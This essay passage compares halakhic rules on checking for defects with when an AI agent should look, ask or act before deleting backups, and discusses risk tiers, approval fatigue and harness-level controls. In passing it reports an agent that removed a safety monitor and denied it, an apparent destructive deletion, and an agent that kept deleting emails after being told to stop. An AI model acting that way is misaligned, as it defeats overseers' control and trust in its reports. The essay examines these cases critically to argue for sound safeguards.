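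Finally, a check may expose something private. File names and dates are usually enough to tell whether a folder is in use, while opening the files could reveal salaries or medical records that the agent has no reason to read. Asking about the folder can also reveal private information if the agent posts the question in a channel that the whole company reads. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes a similar case from the new Model Spec. A user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant, and it must not mention the pregnancy that the user confided in another conversation. The sages who knew about flawed families told only people who would be discreet, and the agent can similarly ask the owner privately.

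The right answer therefore depends on what the agent finds:

| Situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| It hasn't yet looked at dates or use | Look |
| Both folders still fit, and the owner is there | Ask |
| Both still fit, the owner is away and nothing is urgent | Leave both and send a question |
| Only one still fits, and deletion is permanent | Ask, with the evidence in the question |
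| Only one still fits, and the owner can get it back for thirty days | Proceed and report |
| Both still fit, the owner is away and the disk is about to fill | Move one elsewhere and report |

The last two rows depend on a truthful report, which nobody can take for granted. Constantin mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A log the agent can't edit would be a better basis for going ahead than the agent's own account.

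### An agent is not a tenant

The tenant has to ask because Jewish law requires it, and the landlord can't excuse him. An AI agent's duty to check is much weaker, because the person it benefits can cancel it with one sentence. The agent acts for somebody else, who may prefer speed. If the owner says "just delete whatever looks old, I don't care", the agent should usually stop asking. OpenAI has made this explicit by moving side effects to the user level.

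There are two replies to this. First, the owner can give away only what belongs to the owner. If the folders contain customers' records, the customers haven't agreed to a quick guess. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises OpenAI's value of care as including attention to the circumstances of the people affected. Second, an agent often has to guess whether the owner would prefer speed to being asked, and OpenAI tells GPT not to treat predictions about a person's wishes as decisions. Someone who likes quick answers about restaurants may not want a quick guess about the company's only copy of last year's accounts.

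Jewish law does discuss people who act for others, such as the slaughterer whose employer didn't care about defects. Rabbi Frank told him not to inspect, partly because the duty falls on whoever eats the meat. The same reasoning would put an AI agent's duty to check on its owner. That is hard to accept when the agent has seen two folders and the owner may have forgotten the second one.

The tenant also asks one question a year. An agent may take hundreds of actions a day, and if it asks about all of them, people stop reading. AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026) illustrates this with a reviewer who starts out reading each request and after two hours is only clicking. The timing is a sketch, not a measurement, though Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's requests at least fits the picture. The blog's solution is to sort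 actions by what is at stake and whether anyone can undo them:

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Act, and keep a way to undo it | Act, and list it in a summary for later |
| Irreversible | Follow a fixed rule | Ask a person |

Deleting the only copy of something important belongs in the bottom right corner, so the agent asks first. The summary is the weak point, because it protects the owner only if somebody reads it before the thirty days end.

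Sorting actions by risk can help even if the agent is fairly bad at it. Suppose the agent takes 100 actions, one of which is a serious mistake. If it asks about all 100 and the user properly reads one request in five, the user has a 20% chance of catching the mistake. If it asks only about the five that look most dangerous, and the user reads all five, the user catches the mistake whenever it is among them. The short list is better as long as the agent puts the mistake on it more than 20% of the time.

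Besides certification, halakha reduces the number of questions people must ask by reusing earlier rulings. In Gabbay and Koppel's formal model of how Talmudic rulings work, rulings accumulate as circumstances change, and people need a new ruling only when no existing one answers their question. An agent could treat its user's answers in the same way. If the user once explained that "old" means more than a year old, the agent does not need to ask again next month.

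The agent might apply the answer too broadly. The owner may have meant only database copies, for which a year is plenty, and not tax records. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI wants GPT to use what it knows from earlier conversations without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of the present request. The agent should therefore store each answer with the question it answered.

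The analogy works less well for checks that take almost no effort. Teomim excused people from searching an animal for all eighteen defects because the search was so much work, but an AI agent can read ten thousand file names in a few seconds. If effort were the only excuse, the agent would have to check almost everything it could reach before every action.

The argument about flour sieves, that people who have better tools should use them, seems to fit AI agents better than Rabbi Klein's view that nobody has a duty to use tests invented in our time. Listing files is hardly an exotic new test for an agent, and the people who made the tool intended it for that. The main limits on the agent's checking are then rarity, privacy and the weasel's problem of checks without end. Reading everything also takes computing time.

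So effort rarely exempts an agent from looking, but it can still exempt it from asking, because the user has to make the effort to answer. For the owner of the backups, this means the agent looks nearly every time and asks much less often. Halakhic sources don't distinguish so sharply between looking and asking, since the person who went to ask the landlord would also have had to do the searching.

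The most serious objection is that an agent may not know how often it is wrong. Cooks know from experience that dates have worms, but an agent may never have found out how its earlier guesses turned out. Koppel thinks that people need rabbinic approval before relying on an uncountable majority. An agent that assumes "most people mean the older folder" is relying on a majority of this kind, and nobody has approved it. The conclusion in the backup example depended on the 3% figure, and if the true figure is 30%, the agent should ask before making even the recoverable deletion.

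An incompetent slaughterer affects his customers, but an error of this sort can spread further, because many copies of a model may make the same wrong assumption about the same phrase for everyone who uses it. The repetition also makes the error easier to study. Unlike a town with its slaughterers, a developer can try the phrase on thousands of test folders and count the mistakes.

Counting complaints from real users would be less reliable. Most people don't notice that a backup is missing until they need it, which could be years later or never. The count would make the agent look much more accurate than it is.

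If nobody trusts the agent's estimate, the program around it, called the harness, can require it to ask. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) starts from a founder's account of what was apparently the PocketOS deletion. Lambert argues that a written instruction to the model can't prevent this, because the model that is supposed to be under control also decides whether to obey. The post also mentions an agent that kept deleting a Meta employee's emails after she told it to stop. Lambert proposes putting the controls in the harness.

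This is a good reply for permanent deletions, where the harness can stop until a person agrees. It helps less with the two folders. A harness can easily detect that a command deletes something, but it cannot determine which backups the owner meant, so it will show the same request for the right folder and the wrong one. An owner who has approved forty such requests that week may well approve this one too. The agent still has to notice that there are two folders and tell the owner.

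It also has to act on the reply, which the agent that was told to stop deleting emails did not do.
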